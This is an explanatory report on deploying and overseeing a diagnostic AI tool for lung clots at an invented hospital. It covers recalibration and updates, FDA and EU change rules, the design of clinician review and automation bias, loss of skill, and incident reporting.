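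| Choice (invented hospital) | Emboli found in a year | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tool unchanged | 882 | 48 more missed than before |
| Restrict it to scans where it still works | 890 | Two ways of working in one department |
| Recalibrate it to 90% sensitivity | 930 | 630 more false flags |
| Retrain it to 90% sensitivity | 930 | Delay, and possible new errors |
| Withdraw it | 850 | 80 more missed than before |

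Keeping the tool is better than withdrawing it, since even at 80% sensitivity it helps radiologists make 32 more diagnoses than they would alone. The two options would lead to the same number of diagnoses at a sensitivity of about 73%. If the hospital keeps the tool, it should tell the radiologists at once that the tool now misses one in five emboli. If the warning led them to find 70% of the emboli the tool misses, as they did without it, they would find 922 emboli. That may be optimistic, since warning cues produced only a modest gain in the trial by Qazi's team.

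Restricting the tool works when the fault affects only one group of scans. The figure of 890 is for a hospital with two scanners that each handle half the scans, where the tool's sensitivity has fallen to 70% on one scanner and stayed at 90% on the other. On the affected scanner, radiologists find 417 of 500 emboli with the tool and would find 425 without it, so the hospital should switch it off there.

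Recalibration here means moving the alert threshold. It suits cases like the London one, where the model still ranks patients correctly. Under the table's assumptions, the hospital can restore 90% sensitivity by accepting 88% specificity. More than half the flags would then be false, and radiologists might start to dismiss the correct ones too. If the model can barely detect small clots under the new protocol, no reasonable threshold will recover them, and the developer has to retrain it on new images. *PRIME 2.0* advises repeating every pre-launch test after any of these changes to the model.

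*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting a warning threshold and a stop threshold in advance. The invented hospital could use the chart's limit of 80% as its warning threshold and 73%, the point at which the tool no longer adds diagnoses, as its stop threshold. It should not stop using the tool after a single bad month, though, because a monthly estimate of 80% based on 83 emboli has a margin of error of almost nine percentage points either way.

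### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

A hospital usually cannot retrain a commercial model itself, and the developer may need a new FDA submission before releasing a significant change. The Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that US device regulation is based on the assumption that a device will stay largely the same after its review. In December 2022, Congress gave developers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The developer submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises it, the developer can make the planned changes without applying again.

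The FDA describes what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a non-binding guidance document that it reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- **The changes.** The developer lists a limited number of specific changes. For the embolism tool, one might be retraining on images from new scanning protocols to restore 90% sensitivity without reducing specificity. The developer also states how often it expects to update the model, whether updates are automatic and whether every hospital gets the same one.
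- **The test protocol.** The developer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set in advance. It must keep the test data separate from the training data. If the new version fails for a reason it cannot resolve, it does not release that version.
- **The impact assessment.** The developer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination. Retraining the embolism tool for a new protocol might, for example, weaken it on older scanners.

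The protocol should compare each new version with both the original and the version it replaces. With only the second comparison, five updates could each pass despite lowering sensitivity by one percentage point, for a total loss of five points.

A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and the FDA expects most changes to the stated conditions or patients to need a new submission. In one FDA example, software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes has a plan that covers better sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine. If the developer retrains it to detect collapsed lungs too, that change needs a new submission because the plan did not include it, even if the new function is just as accurate. Likewise, the embolism tool's developer could not use a plan for better sensitivity to add detection of torn arteries.

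The developer also has to follow the plan closely. In another FDA example, a developer making a planned change to ventilator software needs a new submission because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the FDA can seize a device if its developer departs from the plan without authorisation.

The developer of Fibresolve, a locked tool for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

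*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports research by Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). They called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was holding developers back. A hospital should ask whether a tool has a plan before buying it, because without one, a significant fix may have to wait for a new FDA review.

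### Changes that need a new assessment in the EU

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a developer makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, even if the system stays with the same user. Recital 128, which explains the rule, gives as examples a new intended purpose and a change of operating system or software architecture that might affect compliance. Changes that the developer specified in advance and included in the initial assessment do not count as substantial. These rules will apply to most AI medical devices only from August 2028.

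The device rules already in force also control changes. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that guidance from the EU's medical device coordination group says changes assessed in advance under the AI Act should not count as changes to the certified device either. A developer could then use one set of planned changes under both laws. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be, and that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the device regulation. Until regulators settle these questions, a cautious developer may save its improvements for a full reassessment, and the hospital would wait longer for them.

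### How updates go wrong

An update can be better on average and still miss patients whom the old version would have caught. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography tool, on 117,709 past examinations from Norway. The tool scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning a high risk of cancer. The newer version gave a 10 to 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642 with the older version. It raised 58 cancers to a 10 but lowered 11 from a 10. In three of those 11 cases, both radiologists had rated the images as at least moderately suspicious.

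The totals were more misleading for the 200 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. The old version gave the top score of 10 to 90 of them and the new version to 89, but 23 cancers had gained the top score and 24 had lost it. The new version also gave a 10 to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 774 for the old version. A hospital should therefore run both versions on the same scans and look at every case where they disagree.

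Users may not know that anything has changed. In the research by Dabek and colleagues, 74% of the authorised plans reported how the developer would notify users. Of those, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions for use, and only 33% included a notice in the software. A radiologist on a night shift is unlikely to reread the instructions. The FDA suggests that developers consider how to show the version alongside the results, and whether users can read the new labelling before an update or decline the update. But hospitals have no general right to refuse an update.

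The FDA also asks whether the developer has a plan for returning to an earlier version. The hospital should settle that plan before installing an update, because a developer that runs its software in the cloud may have already replaced the old version everywhere. Returning to the old version may not be enough. If the invented hospital installed a retrained model to correct the effect of the new protocol and then had to remove it, the old version would still have a sensitivity of only 80%. The hospital would need to be ready to read scans without the tool or restore the old protocol.

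Correcting the model also does not help patients it has already missed. In the two months before an average signal, the tool would leave about 1,460 scans unflagged, and radiologists would have missed about 17 clots on them. Running the corrected version over those scans could help the hospital find some of these patients, though a radiologist would have to check each new flag.

### Locking against frequent updates

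One argument for locking a model is that test results apply only to the version tested. This argument is strong against monthly updates but fairly weak against yearly ones. If the developer released a new version of the embolism tool every month, each would process about 83 emboli at the hospital before being replaced. The hospital needs 140 for its validation test, so it would never finish testing one version on live scans. It could still run each version on archived scans, but that would miss some faults.

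Another argument is that radiologists learn a tool's strengths and weaknesses. They may know that the embolism tool is weak in small outer branches and reliable in large arteries, and an update could change that without their noticing. Suppose a new version flags 45 clots that the old one missed but misses 25 that the old one flagged, raising sensitivity from 90% to 92%. If radiologists catch half of the clots that each version misses, they find ten more emboli a year with the update. They would find fewer than before only if they caught fewer than three of the 25 newly missed clots, while still catching half of the others. The update is worth having on total count alone, but a large clot is usually more dangerous than a small one, and ten extra diagnoses would not make up for the 25 new misses if those were mostly in large arteries. The hospital has to check which clots are newly flagged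 or missed, and tell its radiologists.

The best argument for updating is that a known fault can keep harming patients until it is fixed. Suppose the developer could release a retrained version in three months under an authorised plan, or in nine months if it needed a new submission. At four extra missed emboli a month, the additional six months would lead to 24 more missed diagnoses. A hospital could reduce that number by warning its radiologists or adjusting the threshold, but the delay would still result in some missed emboli.

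Continuous updating, in which the model keeps learning from new cases during use, could remove the delay entirely. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that developers limit how far the model can change. The obvious source of new training data for the embolism tool is the radiologists' reports, but after the protocol change these would wrongly describe 100 of the 200 clots that the tool misses as clear scans. A model trained on those reports would learn to repeat its own mistakes, and it would appear to improve when compared with the same reports. To avoid this, the developer would need independent diagnoses, which take time to collect.

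The hypothetical hospital would do best with a model that stays locked between tested updates, perhaps one a year, with an extra update when monitoring finds a serious fault. This schedule is safe only if the monitoring is good. A hospital that checks a tenth of its scans could go a whole year without noticing that the tool had got worse.

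## Designing the clinician's review of the AI's advice

Until monitoring reveals a fault, the clinician's review is the main protection against a wrong output. At the invented hospital, radiologists reviewing the embolism tool's output still miss 20 clots a year that they would have found without it. A better-designed review might help them catch some of these.

### What a review needs

A reviewer can catch an AI's mistake by using information the AI lacks or by examining the same images independently. The embolism tool analyses only the CT images, but the emergency doctor may have noticed that the 54-year-old woman has a swollen calf, which suggests a clot in the leg that could have travelled to her lungs. If the scan request lists only "short of breath", the radiologist never learns about the calf. She can still examine the images independently, but that means searching the outer branches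 herself, not just glancing at the grey indicator and checking that nothing looks obviously wrong.

Either kind of review takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. If the invented hospital expected its radiologists to spend one minute less on each of the 8,650 unflagged scans, it would save about 144 hours a year, all of them taken from the scans on which omission errors happen.

The reviewer also has to be good enough at the task to recognise a mistake, and free to refuse the advice without asking permission or fearing punishment. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's approval to reject a flag, but not to accept one, is not fully free to refuse the advice.

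### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between developer and hospital. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. The list doesn't mention time, though "support" could include it. For most AI medical devices, these duties start in August 2028.

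Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of AI training and wrong advice still misled them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning in the instructions, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter objects more broadly that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

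US states have been passing their own rules. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes continued efforts this year to restrict autonomous clinical decisions by AI. California's governor signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, it requires providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement when decision-support software informs their care. The July version also barred facilities from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence, as the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains.

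The bill's author, Mia Bonta, supported it by citing the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased model cut clinicians' accuracy from 73% to 62%. But the model misled those clinicians even though they were free to use their own judgement. The law usefully protects clinicians from hospitals that overrule them, but it does much less about clinicians who never disagree with the AI.

Texas Senate Bill 1188 requires a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis to review all records created with it, to standards set by the state's medical board, and to tell patients about the AI (Texas Legislature). The law took effect on 1 September 2025, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*. The review requirement suits an AI-drafted report, but it is less clear what it adds when the embolism tool leaves a scan unflagged, because there may be no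 AI-created record to review.

### Before or after the clinician's own reading

The evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is not strong, though many researchers recommend it. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed altered AI advice almost as often when they had made their own reading first.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared the two orders among 153 primary care doctors diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, and separately among 623 lay people. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Among doctors who received written explanations from a language model, seeing the AI's advice first raised the share of "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong, by 19 percentage points.

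That measure is unreliable, though. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and most of them saw two or three cases where the AI was wrong. A doctor with that accuracy who ignored the AI and saw two such cases would get both wrong 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential.

A better reason to have the clinician judge first is that it records her initial judgment. Suppose the embolism tool hides its output until the radiologist enters "clot" or "no clot". She and the tool would disagree on about 640 scans a year: 570 that only the tool flags (120 of which contain clots) and 70 where only she finds a clot. At five minutes each, reviewing these scans again would take 53 hours a year. If she kept all 70 of her own findings and accepted as many correct flags as before, the hospital would diagnose 950 emboli instead of 930. Pesapane's results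 suggest that she would abandon some of the 70, but the hospital could see which ones.

The tool also moves flagged scans to the top of the queue, so a radiologist can guess the hidden output from a scan's position. If it stopped doing this, patients with clots would be treated later, so the hospital should probably keep the feature and accept that the first reading isn't fully independent.

### Confidence displays and the nudge trial

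A third colour could mark scans that fall just short of the alert threshold. Instead of lowering the embolism tool's threshold to reach 94% sensitivity, the hospital could give an amber indicator to the 670 extra scans that the lower threshold would flag:

| Indicator (invented hospital) | Scans | Emboli | Share with an embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange: flagged | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
| Amber: just below the threshold | 670 | 40 | 6% |
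| Grey: well below the threshold | 7,980 | 60 | 0.75% |

An amber scan is about eight times as likely as a grey one to contain a missed clot, so it deserves a longer search. But the radiologists may treat grey scans as safer than they are, even though those scans contain 60 of the 100 missed clots. A colour may also work better than a percentage, since the clinicians Rahdari and colleagues interviewed disliked probabilistic language.

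Qazi's team tested a more elaborate display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They randomised 72 doctors to diagnose six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. All had some training in using language models (at least ten hours, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*). The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw two cues:

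- A general cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, so that doctors would know roughly how far to trust it.
- A case-specific cue gave a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The trial is the best evidence so far that a display can reduce the harm from wrong advice, but the interval includes gains too small to matter much. The cues were also tested together, so nobody knows whether the benchmark figure helped by itself.

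The errors were also artificial. Three other models may easily detect a mistake that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer, but they are less likely to detect one that ChatGPT makes by itself, because models trained on similar text can share the same misconception. A green light on a shared mistake would make matters worse. A hospital that wants such a display should test it on the tool's real errors, as in a seeded-error test.

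### Explanations

An explanation is meant to help the user judge whether the advice is sound. Xu and colleagues tested four displays: the AI's prediction and confidence with no explanation, a heat map of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, and a written explanation from a language model.

The lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten. With its help, their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Written explanations made them follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and 14.6 without one.

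The doctors had the harder task of naming the condition without a list of options. The AI raised their first-choice accuracy by about 21 points overall. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), though the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, whichever display they saw.

Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, "so a bad explanation gets caught". The data do not establish that, because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the result. The study did find that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better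 with written explanations, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

Other studies of specialists have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues found that dermatologists benefited from explanations resembling their own reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists often followed GPT-4's wrong first choice when it came with a list of alternatives. The format of an explanation seems to matter as much as whether there is one, and no format has proved safe across tasks.

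The embolism tool's explanations have a more basic limitation, which is that the heat map appears only when the tool flags a clot. A radiologist who misses a clot when the indicator is grey has had no explanation to evaluate. It would be more useful for the tool to report which arteries it could not assess, perhaps because the contrast dye had not reached them.

### Reasons for overriding, and training

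Some systems make clinicians type a reason before they reject advice. These reasons can show developers why a tool fails, but the requirement makes disagreement slower than agreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a non-medical experiment in which people corrected an AI less often when doing so took extra effort. A radiologist at the end of a shift could start accepting doubtful flags just to avoid typing a reason.

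The hospital could ask the radiologist for a reason whether she accepts or rejects the tool's flag. For example, she could click once to mark the artery where she sees the clot or to classify the false flag. Either way, she would have to look at the spot. This would not reduce omission errors, because when she and the tool miss the same clot, there is no flag to accept or reject.

Training on a particular tool's weaknesses is more promising than general training in AI, although nobody seems to have tested it well. In the invented validation results, 60 of the tool's 100 misses are in small outer branches. A radiologist who knows this can look more carefully there when a scan is unflagged, whereas a general warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't help her decide where to look. Practice on the tool's past misses would help her recognise similar ones, and the hospital can repeat the seeded-error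 test afterwards to see whether she finds more.

Rahdari and colleagues suggest that the way clinicians consult a language model may also be worth changing. Their participants engaged more deeply when they treated the model as a specialist and wrote it a formal clinical note than when they typed a quick question. The study had 12 participants and did not measure accuracy, so the idea needs testing before a ward redesigns its routine around it.

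### A second reader

A second radiologist can look for clots that both the tool and the first radiologist missed. The tool leaves 8,650 scans unflagged, and the first radiologist finds clots on 50 of them, leaving 8,600 that both have cleared. Rereading a random tenth of those 8,600 at five minutes each would take about 72 hours a year, and the sample would include about five of the 50 clots that both missed.

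Amber scans are a better target. If the first radiologist finds half of the 40 clots on them, the 650 scans she clears still contain the other 20.

| Cleared scans reread (invented hospital) | Scans | Hours a year | Missed emboli covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 860 | 72 | About 5 |
| All amber scans | 650 | 54 | About 20 |
| Every scan | 8,600 | 717 | 50 |

A second reading of the random tenth takes about 14 hours for each missed clot in those scans, compared with less than three hours for the amber scans. The second radiologist will miss some of these clots too, since one radiologist has already missed them, and she will probably miss more if she can see that her colleague and the tool both found nothing. The hospital should hide both results from her.

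The random sample is still useful because it can reveal clots that the tool scores far below its threshold, which a hospital would miss if it reread only amber scans. The hospital could reread every amber scan, plus a small random sample for monitoring.

A second reading does more good the sooner it happens. If it is done the next morning, staff may be able to reach a patient at home while treatment can still help, but a reading at the end of the quarter can only improve the statistics.

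### When the reviewer makes the AI worse

All of this assumes that the clinician improves on the AI, which is no longer safe to assume for every task. Rahdari and colleagues summarise a trial with 92 practising physicians in which doctors with GPT-4 made better management decisions than doctors without it, but GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did not benefit from AI predictions on average because they gave them too little weight.

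The gap was much larger in the study by Xu and colleagues. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. Doctors who saw its predictions put the right diagnosis first only about a third of the time, and included it in their top three about 60% of the time. They could have done better on the second measure by always including the AI's answer in their list. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because the researchers chose the images to set its accuracy. The doctors also could not examine the patient or take a history, but they still discarded a lot of good advice.

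Whether a reviewer helps depends on who would be right without the other. For the embolism tool, there are four possibilities:

| Without the other's help (invented hospital) | Emboli | Tool alone finds | Clinicians alone find | Clinicians with the tool find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both find the clot | 780 | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| Only the tool finds it | 120 | 120 | 0 | 100 |
| Only clinicians find it | 70 | 0 | 70 | 50 |
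| Neither finds it | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 850 | 930 |

Clinician review is worthwhile here. Compared with the tool alone, clinicians add 50 diagnoses and lose 20 by rejecting correct flags. They also reject false flags, and without their review up to 450 patients a year might start blood thinners they don't need.

A better tool could reverse the first part of that result. Suppose a new version flagged 980 of the 1,000 emboli, while clinicians still accepted about 98% of correct flags and found half of the emboli it missed. They would find 968 emboli, 12 fewer than the tool alone. On these assumptions, clinicians reject more correct flags than they find missed emboli once the tool's sensitivity passes about 96%.

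The hospital still needs the radiologist to catch false flags and notice other diseases on the scan, but it could change what she is allowed to do alone. She could, on her own authority, add a clot that the tool missed, but a second radiologist would have to agree before she rejected a flag. With the current tool, this would require about 470 second opinions a year, or 39 hours at five minutes each, and might recover some of the 20 correct flags that radiologists now reject. Because the rule limits her authority to reject flags, it makes sense only where the hospital's own figures show that rejections are doing harm.

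Changing how the tool and the first reader work together would not help the 30 patients whose clots neither would find. Those patients depend on a second reader, another test or a doctor who keeps suspecting an embolism after a negative report.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on AI may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced an AI that highlights growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies they performed without the AI.

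A fall of six percentage points in a few months is alarming, but the study was observational. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, and doctors may have been busier. The study also can't show whether doctors lost skill or were just making less effort. An endoscopist used to a highlighted box may search less actively without having forgotten how, and might recover quickly.

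Trainees may instead never acquire the skill. The study by Xu and colleagues also included 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. This doesn't show that AI made them worse. But across the study, the people who did worst unaided deferred most, so people who lose skill could defer more and then get less practice.

At the invented hospital, a loss of skill would matter even while the tool is working, because radiologists need that skill to find the emboli the tool misses. It would also undermine the plan for withdrawing the tool. The hospital expects its radiologists to find 850 emboli without the tool, but that figure dates from before they got used to it. If they now found 800, a week-long software failure would do more harm than the plan allows for.

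Switching the tool off for one scan in ten would keep radiologists in practice, but it would lose about eight of the net 80 diagnoses gained each year. Practice on archived scans avoids that loss. So does having radiologists enter their own reading before the tool reveals its output, which gives them practice on every scan. The hospital could also track those first readings over time, and would see a decline in skill before it had to do without the tool.

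### Whether the reviewer is there to take the blame

A more cynical view is that the clinician reviews the AI's advice so that there is somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. A radiologist fits the description if the hospital gives her three minutes per scan, shows her the tool's answer before she reads the scan, and relies on her signature as proof of independent review.

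California came close to legislating on this in 2026. According to a separate *Legislative Analysis* (2026) by the Medical Board of California, the April version of a second bill, AB 2575, would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding or relying on decision-support software. California law already prevents a defendant who developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that AB 2575 would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that they were no longer liable because a clinician had failed to override the software.

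Nurses' unions supported the bill. National Nurses United argued that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients, and that employers wanted machines to overrule nurses. Hospitals opposed it. The California Hospital Association replied in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that providers use AI to assist with care, not to make decisions. The association also objected in *Bill Tracker* that the bill would have barred hospitals from acting against a worker who overrode the software, even when a patient was harmed. The governor vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979.

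The hospitals had a point about discipline, since a nurse who ignores a correct sepsis alert for no reason shouldn't be immune from it. Their main argument, that AI only assists, is weaker on the lawsuit provision, because the hospital still chose the software, its threshold, its display and the time available to check it. California clinicians now have a protected ability to use their own judgement, but not the protection AB 2575 would have given them when they use it to refuse the software's advice.

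The charge is fair in some hospitals but not in others. A hospital can find out whether it applies by checking how long its radiologists spend on unflagged scans, how often they overrule the tool, and what happened to the last one who overruled it and was wrong. If nobody has ever had the time or nerve to disagree with the tool, the signature on a report is very little evidence that the radiologist reviewed the tool's advice.

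## Recognising, recording and reporting incidents

When a radiologist fails to catch a wrong output, the hospital can learn from the error only if somebody notices it and connects it with the tool. At the invented hospital, the embolism tool causes 20 of the 50 emboli a year that radiologists miss on unflagged scans, but nobody can tell from a single case whether it is one of the 20. Before anybody investigates a given patient's case, the chance that the clot would have been found without the tool is therefore 40%.

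### Why these incidents go unnoticed

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that patients and their families are often the first to notice harm but rarely know that AI played a part in their care. The 54-year-old woman in the invented example knows that she had a scan and that a doctor told her she had a chest infection, so any complaint she makes will be about the doctor.

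Staff are not much better placed to notice that the software has missed a clot. The miss leaves only a grey indicator, like the one on thousands of scans that really are clear, whereas a false flag leaves an orange alert and a heat map that a later reader can compare with the images. If a second scan reveals the clot, the obvious explanation is that a radiologist overlooked something small, since this happened long before radiologists had software.

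Clinicians also can't report an error they haven't noticed. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the US health system MedStar, described simulations in which physicians received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

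Hospitals miss much patient harm even when no AI is involved. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals about 266 cases of harm to Medicare patients that its reviewers had identified. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% were absent from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and that it was unclear whether another 16% had been captured. Staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm. For the same reason, they could easily leave out a missed embolism that looks like a chest infection.

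A hospital can find some incidents without waiting for staff to report them, and near misses are the easiest to find. Radiologists at the invented hospital diagnose 50 emboli a year on scans the tool did not flag. A simple computer search can list these cases by finding unflagged scans whose signed radiology reports describe a clot. The list shows where the tool is weak, and nobody has to admit a mistake to produce it.

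A similar search can find some of the 50 patients whose clots the radiologists missed. Each month, the hospital could list everyone with an unflagged scan and a negative report who was diagnosed with an embolism within the next 90 days. The search would miss patients who went to another hospital, recovered without treatment or died without a diagnosis. It would also pick up a few whose clots formed after the scan, so a radiologist would have to recheck the original images.

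### What to record

Most of the useful evidence is soon lost unless the hospital stores it automatically. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, divide the work between the clinician who reports an event and the people who investigate it. The clinician describes the patient, the tool, its output, the output that would have been safe, what the staff did and how the problem was discovered. Investigators add technical details such as the model version and the system's logs. This division seems sensible, because a radiologist on a night shift has no time to look for a version number and may not know where to find it.

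For the embolism tool, the most useful records are these:

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Software version and threshold | Whether the hospital was running the version it tested, and which version to rerun |
| Input images | Whether the tool received the right scan, complete and in the right format |
| Output, with the time it appeared | Whether the tool missed the clot or never ran, and whether the radiologist saw its output before reading the scan |
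| Radiologist's reading before seeing the output | Whether she had found the clot by herself |
| Radiologist's final reading | Whether she changed her mind |
| Later diagnosis and treatment | Whether the report was wrong, and what harm followed |

The clinician's reading before the tool's output appears is the most informative record, but it is also the least often available. If a radiologist enters "clot", sees the grey indicator showing that the tool flagged no clot, and changes her answer to "no clot", the tool very probably contributed to the missed clot. If she enters "no clot" both times, the indicator did not change her mind, though she may have searched less carefully because she knew the tool would check the scan too.

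If the tool's output is on screen from the start, the radiologist has no earlier, unaided reading to record. The hospital can instead mix the scan into a set of ordinary ones and ask several radiologists to read them without the tool. If most of them find the clot, the original radiologist could probably have found it too. That makes it more plausible that the tool misled her, but she may just have been tired. This evidence is enough to guide a correction, though a court may want firmer proof of what caused the harm.

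Mui and colleagues advise reviewing an incident even when the logs or the version number are missing, and treating the missing information as a fault to correct. If hospitals reviewed only well-documented incidents, those with the worst records would learn the least.

### From a flag to a correction

Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, manages more than 100 algorithms and has built AI incidents into the safety reporting system that its staff already use. Joyce and colleagues describe how it works:

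1. A member of staff files an ordinary safety report and uses a flag to indicate that AI may have been involved.
2. A clinician with AI expertise and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual safety review. They work with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, the two people accountable for it.
3. The reviewers look for the root cause. The clinical reviewer records the event, its severity, its cause and the harm it could have done, including cases where somebody prevented the harm.
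4. The two owners carry out the correction.
5. If the event is severe, the reviewers alert the leaders of AI governance.

Complaints that don't involve safety, such as a tool being hard to use, go to a separate central record. Dashboards track the number and severity of events for each tool and location, so managers can see when a problem recurs.

Naming the owners in advance deals with much of the "accountability vacuum" that Agyei describes, because the review starts with someone who has to act on it. Staff also don't need to learn a second reporting system. But Joyce and colleagues don't report how many incidents the flag has caught, and one of them, Nicoleta Economou, runs Duke's programme.

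The procedure also depends on somebody suspecting the AI. MedStar has a similar option in its system. According to Healthcare Innovation, Ratwani said at an event on AI safety reporting that this was "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else for the problem. MedStar is also working towards testing its AI tools regularly.

A hospital could also flag AI involvement automatically instead of relying on the reporter to do it. When someone files a safety report, the system could check whether an AI tool had processed that patient's data and attach the output. Every report of a missed lung clot at the hypothetical hospital would then include the embolism tool's result, even if the reporter hadn't thought of the tool. This requires a complete list of the hospital's AI tools, which Joyce and colleagues recommend keeping anyway.

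For the review, Mui and colleagues adapt the morbidity and mortality conference, a meeting where surgeons discuss cases that went badly so they can learn from them. Reviewers classify each event by its trigger, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care and the corrective action. In the woman's case, the trigger was a clot in a small outer branch. The mechanism was a missed detection, possibly followed by a shortened search. The effect was a negative report and no blood thinner.

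Two clinicians tried the scheme on five illustrative medication cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so they probably knew what the categories were supposed to mean. Staff at another hospital, with a real case and incomplete logs, would probably agree less often.

A more basic limitation of reviewing cases individually is that it can miss an overall increase in errors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes the causal analysis of one incident from the analysis of many incidents together. A review team could examine all 50 missed clots at the invented hospital and reasonably conclude each time that a radiologist had overlooked something small. The hospital would find the 20 extra misses only by comparing readings with and without the tool. Individual reviews are better at explaining how a miss happened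 and what might prevent the next one.

### US device reports

If the tool is a medical device, US law requires hospitals to report some incidents externally, as the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explains. A hospital that suspects a device-related death must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten work days. For a serious injury, it has the same deadline but reports only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. It must also send the FDA a summary of these reports by 1 January each year. Nursing homes and outpatient centres have the same duties, but doctors' offices do not.

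Under the rule, reproduced by FindLaw, the hospital must report a death when information from any source "reasonably suggests" that a device may have caused or contributed to it, even if the hospital is not sure the device was at fault. User error can count as a cause. So if the woman comes back with life-threatening clots, the hospital should report the case to the manufacturer even though it cannot tell whether the grey indicator misled the radiologist.

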